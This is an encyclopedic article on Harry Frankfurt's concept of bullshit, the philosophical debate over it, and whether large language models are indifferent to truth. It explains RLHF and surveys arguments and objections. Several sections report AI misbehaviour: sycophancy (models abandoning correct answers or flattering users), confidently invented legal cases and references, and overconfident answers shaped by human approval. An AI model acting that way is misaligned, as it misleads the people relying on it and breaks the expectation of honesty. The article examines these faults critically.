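# Frankfurt's concept of bullshit and whether language models are indifferent to truth

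## Frankfurt's concept of bullshit and how a language model comes to speak

In philosophy, bullshit is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, distinguished it from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care what the truth is. The essay first appeared in a journal in 1986, and a 2005 book edition made it a classic. Since 2023, many writers have applied the term to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce true and false statements in the same fluent and assured tone. Whether the term fits depends partly on facts about the models and partly on what indifference to truth is, which Frankfurt's readers have disagreed about for more than twenty years.

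### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt started from the philosopher Max Black's definition of humbug as deceptive misrepresentation, "short of lying", of somebody's own thoughts, feelings or attitudes. He tried this out on a Fourth of July orator who speaks bombastically of a great and blessed country whose founders, under divine guidance, gave mankind a new beginning. The orator would be lying only if he wanted his listeners to believe things about American history that he himself thinks false, and he doesn't particularly care what they believe about the Founding Fathers. He wants them to think of him as a patriot with deep feelings about his nation's origins, proud of its history and humble before God.

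Black's definition fits the orator well, but Frankfurt thought it missed the essential point, which he looked for in an anecdote about Ludwig Wittgenstein. Fania Pascal, who knew Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s, was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. When he called, she croaked that she felt like a run-over dog. Wittgenstein was disgusted and told her that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt grants that the reaction is absurd, if it happened as she tells it, and asks what could have provoked it. His answer is that she described her own state without caring whether the description was accurate. He calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. Pascal was not lying, since she did feel bad, and she had not made a careless mistake, because a mistake presupposes some attempt to get the thing right.

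For Frankfurt, bullshit requires pretense as well as indifference to truth. In a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound, and everyone understands that nobody has to stand by them later. Frankfurt does not count this loose talk as bullshit, because nobody pretends that it is anything else. The liar and the bullshitter both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides that he is leading his audience away from the facts as he sees them, while the bullshitter hides that the truth or falsity of his statements is of no central interest to him. The bullshitter therefore misrepresents what he is doing, whether or not he also misrepresents the world.

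Indifference and concealment do not quite fit together in the essay. Pascal seems indifferent to accuracy, but it is hard to see what a patient would be concealing with an offhand simile. Later writers on language models separate the two. They call speech soft bullshit if the speaker only disregards the truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker also tries to mislead the audience about what he is doing.

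Under Frankfurt's definition, bullshit can be true. He compares it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and is defective only in how it was made. Checking a statement against the facts therefore does not show whether it is bullshit, because a false statement may be an honest error and a true one may come from someone who would have said it whether or not it was true. Bullshit can also be carefully crafted. Frankfurt's clearest examples come from advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word exactly right for the effect they want.

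Lying is in one respect more demanding than bullshitting. A liar must think he knows what is true and must fit his falsehood into the surrounding facts, whereas a bullshitter can make up the surrounding details too. Frankfurt cites a character in an Eric Ambler novel whose father taught him never to tell a lie when he could bullshit his way through. Frankfurt suspects that the father liked having more room to improvise.

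Near the end of the essay, while discussing St Augustine's classification of lies, Frankfurt restates the distinction in terms of reasons. For most people, the falsity of a statement is a reason not to make it, even if other motives easily override that reason. For the rare person who lies for the love of deceiving, whom Augustine regarded as the only real liar, falsity is a reason to make the statement. For the bullshitter, it is no reason either way. This is the essay's most exact account of the distinction, and it requires little of someone for them to count as caring about truth. A person who regularly says false things out of vanity or fear may still have the ordinary reluctance to do so. He is then weak or a liar, but not a bullshitter by Frankfurt's definition, because he cared about the truth even though he cared more about something else.

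Frankfurt's best-known claim is that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. He argues that liars, like truth-tellers, have to pay attention to the facts, whereas people who habitually assert whatever suits them may gradually stop doing so. *When's bullshit genuine bullshit*, a review of the 2025 anniversary edition in the Dublin Review of Books, questions this, citing Hitler and Goebbels, whose deliberate and colossal lies served policies that killed millions. It suggests that bullshitters hardly need to be taken seriously by comparison. The example is good evidence against the claim that bullshit does more damage than lying, but it doesn't address Frankfurt's argument about habits. He offers no evidence for that argument, though. Whether bullshitting erodes a person's attention to fact more than lying does is an empirical question, and Frankfurt tries to answer it by reflection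 alone.

Frankfurt attributes the prevalence of bullshit more to circumstances than to character. Bullshit is unavoidable, he writes, whenever circumstances require people to talk without knowing what they are talking about. Public figures are often in this position, and so is anyone who believes that a responsible citizen must have an opinion on everything. He finds a deeper cause in forms of scepticism that deny any reliable access to an objective reality. A person who has given up on describing the world correctly may try instead to be sincere about himself, as though he were easier to know than the rest of the world. Frankfurt concludes that this kind of sincerity is bullshit too.

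### Bullshit as a property of the text

In *Deeper into Bullshit* (2002), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Frankfurt had looked only at the speaker. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists two senses of the noun "bullshit". Frankfurt's concept is close to the sense "trivial or insincere talk or writing", and insincerity depends on the speaker's state of mind. Cohen was interested in the other sense, "nonsense, rubbish", which applies to a statement regardless of who makes it or why.

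Indifference to truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for bullshit in Cohen's sense. In his counterexample, an honest reader believes a passage whose author did not care whether it was true, and repeats it in good faith. She utters bullshit without disregarding the truth herself. Someone can also speak with complete indifference and by luck say something true and sensible, which Cohen would not call bullshit.

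Cohen replaced it with what he called unclarifiable unclarity. A text has this fault when it is obscure and any clear version would no longer be recognisable as a version of what it said. Cohen borrowed a test from a colleague, Arthur J. Brown, which is to add or remove a "not" and see whether the sentence becomes more or less plausible. If it does not, the reader has grasped nothing in it. The test gives only a sufficient condition, and Cohen allowed that other textual faults also deserve to be called bullshit. These include arguments with gross defects of logic or evidence, and claims nobody can check, such as the remark that people think about sex far more today than they did a century ago. He added that bullshit cannot suggest anything worth thinking about, so as to exclude good poetry, which may also resist clarification.

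Cohen started from the text partly out of fairness. Readers can see the text but not the process that produced it, so a charge of indifference to truth may wrong an honest author. He quotes a sentence about dialectic by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar as a wonderful paradigm of bullshit, but adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

Frankfurt wrote a reply, which is now the postscript to his book. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), a review of the anniversary edition, he objected to Cohen's refusal to define "clear". Without a definition, nobody can say how unclear a text must be, or whether its obscurity is permanent. Original work often looks impenetrable until scholars have studied it for decades. These are fair complaints against Cohen's criterion, but they don't address his example of the honest reader who repeats rubbish. Frankfurt also said he did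 not doubt Cohen's claim that the kind of bullshit he had described was only one of many.

The counterexample shows that indifference to truth is not the essence of everything called bullshit, but it leaves Frankfurt's account of his own kind of bullshit standing. Cohen accepts this. He had drafted his cases as refutations before concluding that he and Frankfurt were describing different things. Cohen's approach has the advantage that it can be applied to a machine without taking a view on what, if anything, goes on in the machine's mind. However, its main criterion misses most of what troubles people about chatbots. A statement that cites an invented court case or gives a wrong date is clear, and adding "not" to it changes its plausibility a great deal. If something is wrong with such a statement beyond its being false, the fault lies in how it was produced, which is what Frankfurt's account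 addresses.

### Speakers who care whether they are right

*What's Wrong with Bullshit* (Cova, 2024) quotes a more awkward case for Frankfurt, from the philosopher Thomas Carson. A politician opposes abortion but does not want to lose voters who support the right to it. Somebody asks her whether she would nominate judges to the United States Supreme Court who support *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion. She replies that many factors matter, that the Court is a venerable institution and a pillar of democracy, and that she would choose a person of outstanding intellect who follows the Constitution as written. She takes care that her statements are true, because she does not want to be caught in a falsehood on television, but most people would still say that she is bullshitting.

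Frankfurt says the bullshitter pays attention to the facts only insofar as they affect whether he gets away with what he says, and the politician's accuracy seems to be that sort of precaution. So one might revise the definition to say that a bullshitter does not care about truth for its own sake. Cova rejects this revision, for good reason. A scientist might want a Nobel Prize more than the truth, and scrutinise his evidence because only a correct theory will win it. He does not care about truth for its own sake either, but his papers are not bullshit. The revision would also turn almost every liar into a bullshitter, since hardly anyone lies purely for the pleasure of it, and so would erase Frankfurt's original distinction between lying and bullshit.

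Carson's case is therefore a counterexample to the simple formula that a bullshitter takes no interest in whether his statements are true, and it suggests a better one. The politician and the scientist both have ulterior motives for accuracy, but the facts determine what the scientist will say, whereas the politician uses them only to rule out statements that could embarrass her. She then chooses among the remaining statements by their effect on voters.

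Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, restate an account that they first put forward in 2017 and that applies directly to the politician. They treat conversation as a joint inquiry, which the participants divide into smaller questions, such as when the bus leaves or how cold it is outside. At any moment, some such question is under discussion. A speaker bullshits with respect to that question if she offers a statement as an answer to it without being concerned to give either an answer that her evidence suggests is true or one that it suggests is false. An honest speaker wants to give the first kind of answer, and a liar the second. The politician wants to give neither, because she does not want the question about judges to be answered at all, and whether her remarks about venerable institutions are true makes no difference to that.

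The revision handles Carson's politician because it requires indifference to the question rather than to the truth of the sentence. Cova still argues that it is both too broad and too narrow, and his examples of bullshit that it excludes come from a menu and a CV. A French restaurant lists a "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree", which turns out to be fish and potatoes. The menu's writer knew what was in the dish, wanted the name to match it, and told diners what they wanted to know. The same is true of a student who spent two months typing survey answers into a spreadsheet and wrote on his CV that he was responsible for data management, integration and integrity. Cova instead proposes that a claim is bullshit when it looks interesting at first sight but proves not to be on closer inspection.

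This would be a refutation only if a single account had to cover everything that people call bullshit, and after Cohen there is little reason to expect one. Anyone can find the fault in the puffed-up menu by reading it slowly, without knowing anything about its author. The fault is a defect of the product, so the menu is an example of Cohen's kind of bullshit, and we learn little from it about indifference.

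Cova's other examples are people who meet the definition, though he finds it strange to say that they bullshit. Bob has an illness with very good and very bad days, and he is so tired of questions about his health that he always answers "fine" without thinking. A philosophy student hears that other specialists reject his teacher's reading of a great philosopher. He does not look into it, writes in the exam what the teacher wants to read, and passes.

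Bob is the weaker example. The people who ask how he is are worried and want to know, and he gives them the same answer whether his day is good or bad. That is close to what Wittgenstein criticized Pascal for, and calling it bullshit is harsh but hardly absurd. An automatic "fine" between acquaintances is different because the question is usually just a greeting.

The student is harder to dismiss. He would have written the opposite if his teacher had held the opposite view, so the truth about the great philosopher has no influence on his answer. But he hides very little, since everyone knows that candidates write for the marker, and this makes it feel wrong to call his answer bullshit. He is probably not bullshitting if bullshit requires concealment, but he is if indifference to the truth is enough. In that case, the result seems odd only because the word is so rude and what he does is so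 ordinary.

Frankfurt first wrote as if a statement were either a lie or bullshit, but in his reply to Cohen, which Stokke and Fallis quote, he allowed that it can be both. Advertisers, for example, decide what to say without caring what the truth is, and sometimes they also know that what they say is false. Stokke and Fallis try out a test to separate such people from ordinary liars. Under this test, the truth does not guide a speaker if she would have said the same thing for the same reason had she believed the opposite about its truth.

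Stokke and Fallis give two examples, both involving liars. Louise wants to sell a customer an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, which she does not believe. Jerry turns down a dinner invitation by saying that he is dining with his mother, when he means to stay at home and watch television. Louise would have mentioned the rain only to make the sale even if she had believed in it, so she is bullshitting as well as lying. Jerry, by contrast, would have mentioned dinner with his mother because it was true, if he had really had those plans. Stokke and Fallis offer this analysis tentatively and concede that Jerry's case depends on how one fills in the story, since he arguably bullshits too if his overriding aim is to avoid the dinner. The test is still useful because it lets us ask what would change if a speaker's beliefs changed, instead of what she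 cares about.

### From predicting words to pleasing readers

A large language model is a computer program that contains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a good model gives a high probability to "Canberra" and a lower one to "Sydney". To produce an answer, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

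The numbers in the network start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. At each point the network computes probabilities for the next word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the word the author wrote. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any kind of text. The procedure works the same way on an encyclopedia entry and a conspiracy theorist's blog post, without checking whether either is true. Facts still influence the network, because much of what people write is true and knowledge of the subject helps in predicting it.

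After pretraining, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce a list of further questions, as on an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with examples of good answers for it to imitate. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and people mark which one they prefer. Because people cannot read every answer that training requires, developers use these judgements to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer to a given request.

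In the standard version, the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. A penalty usually keeps the language model close to its earlier version, because otherwise it can end up producing odd text that happens to score well.

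The score predicts approval, so it tracks accuracy to the extent that the people who compared the answers noticed errors and minded them. Developers have since added other signals, such as judgements by other models and automatic checks that answers in mathematics and computer code are right.

Two common faults of the finished systems are hallucination and sycophancy. A hallucination is a fluent, confident output that is false or unsupported, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy, as when a model drops a correct answer because the user objects to it.

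## The argument that language models are bullshitters

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users soon noticed that it invented facts, and "hallucination" became the usual word for these inventions. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu proposed "bullshitting" instead in *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), published in Undark. Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, made a longer case in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that ChatGPT and similar programs produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense every time they answer, even when the answer is right.

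### Neither lies nor hallucinations

Hicks, Humphries and Slater start from the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the hearer to believe. Lying therefore requires beliefs and intentions, and they doubt that a language model has either in the way people do. They argue that even if a model has goals of some sort, its goal is to produce convincing text, whereas a liar must also aim to lead people away from what he believes is true.

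*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of the argument in Scientific American, objects to the word "hallucination" because it implies perception. The article compares ChatGPT with Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. Macbeth's eyesight normally shows him what is in front of him, but here it fails. ChatGPT perceives nothing, so it cannot misperceive. A false answer is not a breakdown either, since the program picks likely words in the same way whether the result is true or false. Bergstrom and Ogbunu likewise regard a chatbot's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars as normal operation, because the designers built the program to make up plausible replies.

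The journalist Benj Edwards had suggested "confabulation", the psychological term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory with something false. The three philosophers reject this too, because it implies that the model fills gaps only when it goes wrong and otherwise remembers things.

These are good reasons not to take "hallucination" literally. But engineers can use the word for a type of output without supposing that the model perceives anything, and the philosophers mainly worry about what it suggests to everyone else. People who think that a chatbot misperceives the world may expect better sources to fix the problem. They may also blame the program when they should blame the people who made it or relied on it.

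### The case for soft bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater introduced the distinction between soft and hard bullshit to resolve the tension in Frankfurt's essay between indifference and concealment. Both kinds require indifference to truth, but only hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.

They count soft bullshit as bullshit partly because they think talk without regard for truth does the damage Frankfurt feared, whether or not the speaker is hiding anything. Frankfurt's own examples also require it. He mentions Marlboro advertisements that suggest smokers are as brave as cowboys, and it is hard to believe the advertisers were pretending to think so.

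They are "quite certain" that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter. With the steps they leave implicit, their argument runs as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if whatever produces it is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths.
4. If it has some, they correspond to what its designers built it to do, which is to produce text that a person might have written. That is an aim to be convincing, and not an aim to be accurate.
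5. So in neither case does ChatGPT intend to convey truths.
6. It does not intend to hide truths either, because it does not care about truth at all.
7. Anything that makes statements without intending to convey the truth or to hide it is indifferent to truth.
8. ChatGPT makes statements: it produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions, and no person chooses them.
9. So what ChatGPT produces is bullshit, and at least soft bullshit.

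Without the premise about hiding truths, the argument would also classify liars as bullshitters, since they do not intend to convey truths either. The premise about making statements excludes rocks. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge that a rock cares about nothing and that it would be absurd to call it a bullshitter for that reason.

The argument is meant to work whatever one thinks about machine minds, which explains its proponents' confidence. In a recorded talk, *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries even treats it as true by definition that language models cannot care about truth. But if a machine counts as indifferent simply because it has no mind, the conclusion tells us very little. A telephone speaking clock also produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions, and it cares about nothing, yet nobody would call it a bullshitter, because what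 it says depends on the time.

The natural reply is that engineers built the speaking clock to give the correct time, whereas ChatGPT's designers built it to sound like a person. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on the machine's purpose rather than its lack of a mind. The conclusion then has to follow from what the designers built ChatGPT to do, even if the model has no intentions.

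### What hard bullshit adds

Hard bullshit requires someone who tries to mislead, so the argument for it needs further assumptions about intention. Hicks, Humphries and Slater offer several ways to supply them, but Hicks says in *For Media Students and Professionals* that they argue for this part only "guardedly".

One option is to attribute the intention to the user. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT wants the teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it, and does not much care whether its claims are true. On this view, the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine". The philosophers find this incomplete, because people can also produce bullshit with a pen, and nobody calls a pen a bullshit machine. Unlike a pen, ChatGPT composes the essay. The option also covers only some users, since someone who asks a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine usually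 wants the truth.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also suggests that the program has a function, and that a function can serve as an intention. Developers repeatedly adjust a model and keep the changes that make its text more humanlike, much as breeders select animals. Some philosophers of mind explain the aims of animals and people through this kind of selection. If this approach is right, ChatGPT has something like the aim of seeming to be a normal conversation partner. A reader who takes it for one is mistaken about what it is doing, and on this view the program has misled that reader.

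They support this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as though it had beliefs and desires when that helps to predict its behaviour. They argue that we predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if we assume it wants to convey truth, and better if we assume it has the aims of a hard bullshitter. They do not test this claim, though it is testable. It also looks doubtful for easy questions, since anyone who expects a good model to name the right capital of Australia will nearly always predict its answer correctly.

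Another difficulty is that Frankfurt's bullshitter hides his indifference to the truth of his statements, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater mostly describe a program that passes itself off as a being with beliefs and intentions. Someone can misrepresent who he is without being indifferent to truth. A spy living under a false name, for example, deceives everyone about his identity but may still be scrupulous about every fact he reports. Chatbots also commonly tell users that they are AI systems, which would be odd if their function were to conceal it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have a better version of the claim, that the designers made ChatGPT give the impression of caring about truth. Its assured tone and neatly formatted references support this version, which matches what Frankfurt had in mind.

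In his talk, Humphries sets a stricter condition for hard bullshit than he and his colleagues did in the paper. They set consciousness aside and allowed that a function might be enough, whereas in the talk he says that language models are hard bullshitters if they are conscious. He does not believe that they are close to humanlike intelligence, but he adds that enthusiasts who do should be more worried, because such a system would really intend to deceive us.

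### Correct answers and search engines

Hicks, Humphries and Slater count even ChatGPT's true outputs as bullshit because they follow Frankfurt in locating the fault of bullshit in how it is made. They accept that ChatGPT is right more often than chance, because a likely continuation of human writing will often be true. Human bullshitters also get things right, and a good one mixes in enough truth to be believed. In their view, when ChatGPT is right, the truth of its answer is a by-product of its plausibility.

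The conclusion follows if the process is indifferent to truth, but "ChatGPT is bullshit" sometimes treats the program's errors as proof of that indifference. It says the inaccuracies show that the program is bullshitting "even when it's right". Errors alone cannot show indifference. A doctor reaches her wrong diagnoses by the same reasoning as her right ones, and we conclude that her reasoning is fallible, not that she doesn't care what is wrong with the patient. Because one process produces both true and false answers, there is good reason to stop calling the false ones malfunctions, but that leaves open whether the process responds to the facts.

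This matters for search and other tools, which give a model access to facts it did not learn in training. Developers can connect a model to a database in two ways, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that neither changes its basic character. Training the model on the contents of the database makes similar text more probable, but does not ensure that the model reproduces the information correctly. The model can also send a query to the database and build its answer from the result. The philosophers object that it writes the query as it writes everything else, by estimating what such a query would look like. In their view, it then uses the result to make its answer more convincing, without trying to pass on the information.

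They cite tests from 2023. GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, improved only moderately on simple mathematical questions when researchers connected it to Wolfram Alpha, a program for calculation. It often failed to put a problem in a form Wolfram Alpha could accept. Models with access to search engines were still fairly likely to give fake information unless users gave them very specific instructions. Bergstrom and Ogbunu were also unimpressed by Microsoft's Bing, which had begun to add disclaimers and references to its answers.

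These results are now old, and search and calculation have become ordinary parts of chatbots. Greater reliability would not refute the philosophers, since they allow that bullshit can be accurate, but tool use does raise a problem for them. If a model looks up a train in the current timetable and reports the time it finds, a different timetable would have led to a different answer. This is so even if the lookup is described as an effort to be more convincing. Slater warns students in *Truth, Verification and LLMs* that a language model "is not verifying things with the real world". That is true of a model working from its training alone, but a model that checks the timetable before it answers is doing something very like verifying.

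The three philosophers discussed OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step. They doubted that this would fully solve the accuracy problem, and added that the result might no longer be a large language model but some broader form of AI. Developers now sell systems that reason at length, search the web and run calculations, so by the philosophers' own standard, it is unclear whether their argument still covers the products they named.

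### The model, its makers or its training

Bergstrom and Ogbunu avoid the puzzles about machine intention by arguing that somebody must have the intent, but that it need not be the machine. They deny that language models have beliefs "in the conventional sense", and they admit that bullshitting seems to require more agency than an AI has. On their account, an algorithm bullshits if its creators design it to impress or persuade people without taking care to maximise the truth or logical consistency of its output.

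This turns the charge into a claim about companies, which could be true of some and false of others. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that improving factual accuracy was a significant focus of its work. A company's description of its own priorities is weak evidence, but it is relevant, because on this account a developer who worked hard enough at accuracy would no longer be making a bullshitter. Bergstrom and Ogbunu do not say how much care is enough, and if "maximise" means that nothing else may ever take priority, most newspapers would not meet the standard either.

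Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar position in his Language Log post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, which discusses the Glasgow paper. He agreed with a reader that the models have no motives, and suggested calling their output "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". The phrase fits both the designers who set the machine to work and the student who submits an essay it wrote.

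In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without assuming that the model is a bullshitter or that its designers were careless. Despite the title, he does not think that models lie. He argues that people who compare answers prefer fluent, complete and confident ones and mark down those that admit ignorance, so the model learns to answer the way they prefer. For example, when someone asks when a package will arrive, a model with no access to shipping records says that it should take three to five business days.

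DeVilling calls this "structural indifference", meaning a reward landscape in which truth "carries no gradient". In training, a gradient is the direction in which to change the network's numbers to raise the reward. If truth carries no gradient, being accurate does not in itself raise the reward, so training never pushes the model towards accuracy as such. On DeVilling's definition, a statement is bullshit when its effect on the audience, rather than the evidence, determines how firmly the speaker asserts it. He speaks of bullshit without a bullshitter, since this can happen without anybody intending it.

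Whether training gives no reward for truth is an empirical question, and DeVilling presents no data of his own on it. One of his illustrations also fits his thesis badly. He imagines a model that answers fifty trivia questions with 70 per cent confidence in each answer and gets exactly thirty-five right, but states every answer without qualification. The user cannot tell which answers to doubt, and DeVilling is right to call that misleading. But the model's confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, so something in it tracks how likely it is to be right. Its wording hides this from the user, which is a different fault from indifference to truth.

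DeVilling proposes training models to match the assertiveness of an answer to the evidence for it. He expresses this as a ratio, Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]. The numerator is how assertive an answer is expected to be, judged by its hedges and qualifications, and the denominator is how well sources are expected to support it. A value near 1 means the two are in proportion, and a much higher value means the model asserts more than it can back up. He concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure evidence support, and offers the ratio as an ideal for training.

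The three accounts imply different conclusions about the same model. A company might pay experts to check every answer used in training, reward only accurate ones, and rank an honest "I don't know" above a wrong guess. Bergstrom and Ogbunu would then have to withdraw the charge of bullshit, because the makers would have taken care to make the model accurate. DeVilling would also have to withdraw it, because truth would affect the reward. Humphries would not, because on his account the model cannot care about anything, no matter how it is trained. But his colleagues' argument from design would fail for this model, because its makers would have built it to be accurate as well as convincing.

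Suppose instead that a company cares only about sales, but its customers are experts who reward accuracy and notice every error. The company's indifference would satisfy Bergstrom and Ogbunu's definition, but DeVilling's would not apply, because the customers' ratings would favor true answers. A model's makers can therefore be indifferent to truth even when its training rewards truth.

### From purpose to indifference

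Hicks, Humphries and Slater have continued to emphasise design, titling their 2026 reply to a critic named Licon *LLMs bullshit by design* (listed on the University of Glasgow's *Dr Michael Hicks* page). They reason that because developers built ChatGPT to produce convincing text, it is indifferent to whether the text is true. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the goal that shapes a system does not settle what the system learns to keep track of in reaching that goal.

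The argument's own comparison with natural selection shows that a selection process can produce accurate perception without rewarding it for its own sake. Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, but it produced eyes and brains that are very good at locating nearby predators, because animals that got this wrong tended to die. If the goal of a selection process determined what its products were indifferent to, people would be indifferent to truth too, and Frankfurt could not have contrasted bullshitters with honest speakers.

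Something similar could happen in a language model, since knowledge of a subject helps in predicting text about it. The three philosophers acknowledge that truth and likely text often coincide, but they say that a model tracks truth only "indirectly, and incidentally". That may be a fair description of how the ability arose, but it does not follow that the ability is incidental to what the finished model says. Cova's scientist wants a Nobel Prize more than he wants the truth, and he tracks the facts in order to win it, but the facts still determine what he publishes.

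They therefore need a further premise about what happens inside the model. They supply one in Scientific American, writing that there is little reason to think a chatbot's outputs connect to any internal representation at all. If that were so, nothing in the model could make it produce a true sentence rather than an equally plausible false one. But this is a claim about how trained networks work, so a description of their purpose cannot establish it.

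The paper's best evidence is a set of cases in which ChatGPT's output was plausible but false. In 2023 a lawyer filed a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT, and most of the cases it cited did not exist. When researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological topic, it gave five references whose titles matched no existing paper. The identification numbers were real but belonged to unrelated papers. In both episodes the program got the form right and invented the content, as one would expect if sounding right were all that mattered. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable when people have to talk about things they know nothing about, and a chatbot that has to answer every question is often in that position.

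These cases are weaker evidence about questions whose answers the model has learned. A person who invents a reference because he cannot remember one may still be careful about things he does know. To show that a model is indifferent to truth on those questions too, one would have to test whether it still gives the answer it represents as true when a false one would please the reader more.

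## Objections to calling language models bullshitters

Philosophers began publishing replies to "ChatGPT is bullshit" within months. They dispute whether a language model can make statements at all, whether it bullshits every time it answers, and whether Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right about what ChatGPT is for. The critics generally do not defend chatbots as reliable.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

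An actor who speaks false lines on stage is not bullshitting, even if he doesn't care whether they are true. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) groups acting with quoting and reciting, in which people speak without presenting the words as their own claims. Frankfurt's bullshitter does present his words as his own claims, so the argument that ChatGPT is a bullshitter assumes that the program makes claims.

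Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, argues that the premise that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth is harder to defend than it looks. Hicks, Humphries and Slater treat indifference as the mere absence of an attitude to truth, which guarantees that a mindless program is indifferent. Fisher grants them this for the sake of argument, but objects that, on the standard view, a speaker says something only if she has the right intentions. The wind in the trees does not say "shhh", and pebbles that happen to form the word "hi" do not greet anyone. If ChatGPT is mindless and so has no intentions, it says nothing, and there is nothing for it to be indifferent about.

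David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan raise a related objection in *Cut the crap* (2025). A human soft bullshitter does not care whether his statements are true, but he could. Whether a language model could care is highly contentious, so Gunkel and Coghlan think comparing the two makes the model look too much like a person. The philosopher Jeremy Wyatt sets out and develops this objection in *Output first*, a talk on the dispute.

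There is now a small literature on whether chatbots can assert things. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to think they can. First, people use chatbots because their answers are informative often enough, and some kinds of training may make informing people part of a model's function. Second, chatbots do different things with words, such as asking, warning, quoting and playing a part, and people don't call a short story a hallucination because it is untrue. Third, after making a claim, chatbots behave much as people do after asserting something. They defend and explain the claim, mostly avoid contradicting it, and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong.

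Williams and Bayne collect the objections. A model that has learned only from text may know how words go together without grasping what they refer to. It may also lack beliefs and intentions. If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not be asserting it, because they would not mean to say anything. On the philosopher Paul Grice's account, a speaker must intend the hearer to form a belief, partly by recognising that intention. Having such an intention requires some grasp of other minds.

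The last objection concerns the rules of assertion, such as the rule that people should say only what they know. The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that only someone who can suffer for breaking these rules can assert anything. Hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots may meet all these requirements except the last. Users notice when a chatbot is unreliable, and human feedback during training adjusts the model accordingly, but there is little reason to think that current models have interests that a bad reputation could harm. Butlin and Viebahn compare such chatbots to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to complaints,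 yet it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything about the temperature.

Some philosophers try to explain why talking to a chatbot feels like conversation without claiming that the chatbot itself asserts anything. One proposal is that it speaks for someone else, as an eight-year-old sent to buy flour speaks for her father. This resembles Liberman's "bullshit by proxy". Williams and Bayne object that usually nobody has chosen or approved what a general-purpose chatbot says. The proposal works better for a system that issues fines for a police department, if the department takes responsibility for every fine.

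Another proposal, by the philosopher Fintan Mallory, is that users engage in make-believe. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) explain this in *Chatbot apologies* with the constellation Orion. A friend can point you to a patch of sky by telling you to look up from Orion's belt, though neither of you believes there is a hunter there. Likewise, a user can treat a chatbot's sentence as testimony and check it against the world without believing anybody has testified. Williams and Bayne find Mallory's account unsatisfying because on it a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop for make-believe.

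Williams and Bayne's own solution starts from a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may not fully understand the word, she has a limited grasp of other people's minds, and no one holds her to adult norms. Still, she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of abilities. For example, a chatbot probably follows the norms of assertion better than a toddler does, but its ability to reason about other minds is brittle.

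If assertion comes in degrees, bullshitting presumably does too, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater could make the weaker claim that ChatGPT is a proto-bullshitter. That would answer Fisher's worry about the missing speaker. But Williams and Bayne support their view partly with evidence that models have belief-like internal states which affect what they say, and with the argument that informing people may be among a model's functions. Both count against the claim that models are indifferent to truth. A model might still have beliefs and ignore them, as a human bullshitter does, but anyone who says so can no longer argue that models are bullshitters because they have no minds.

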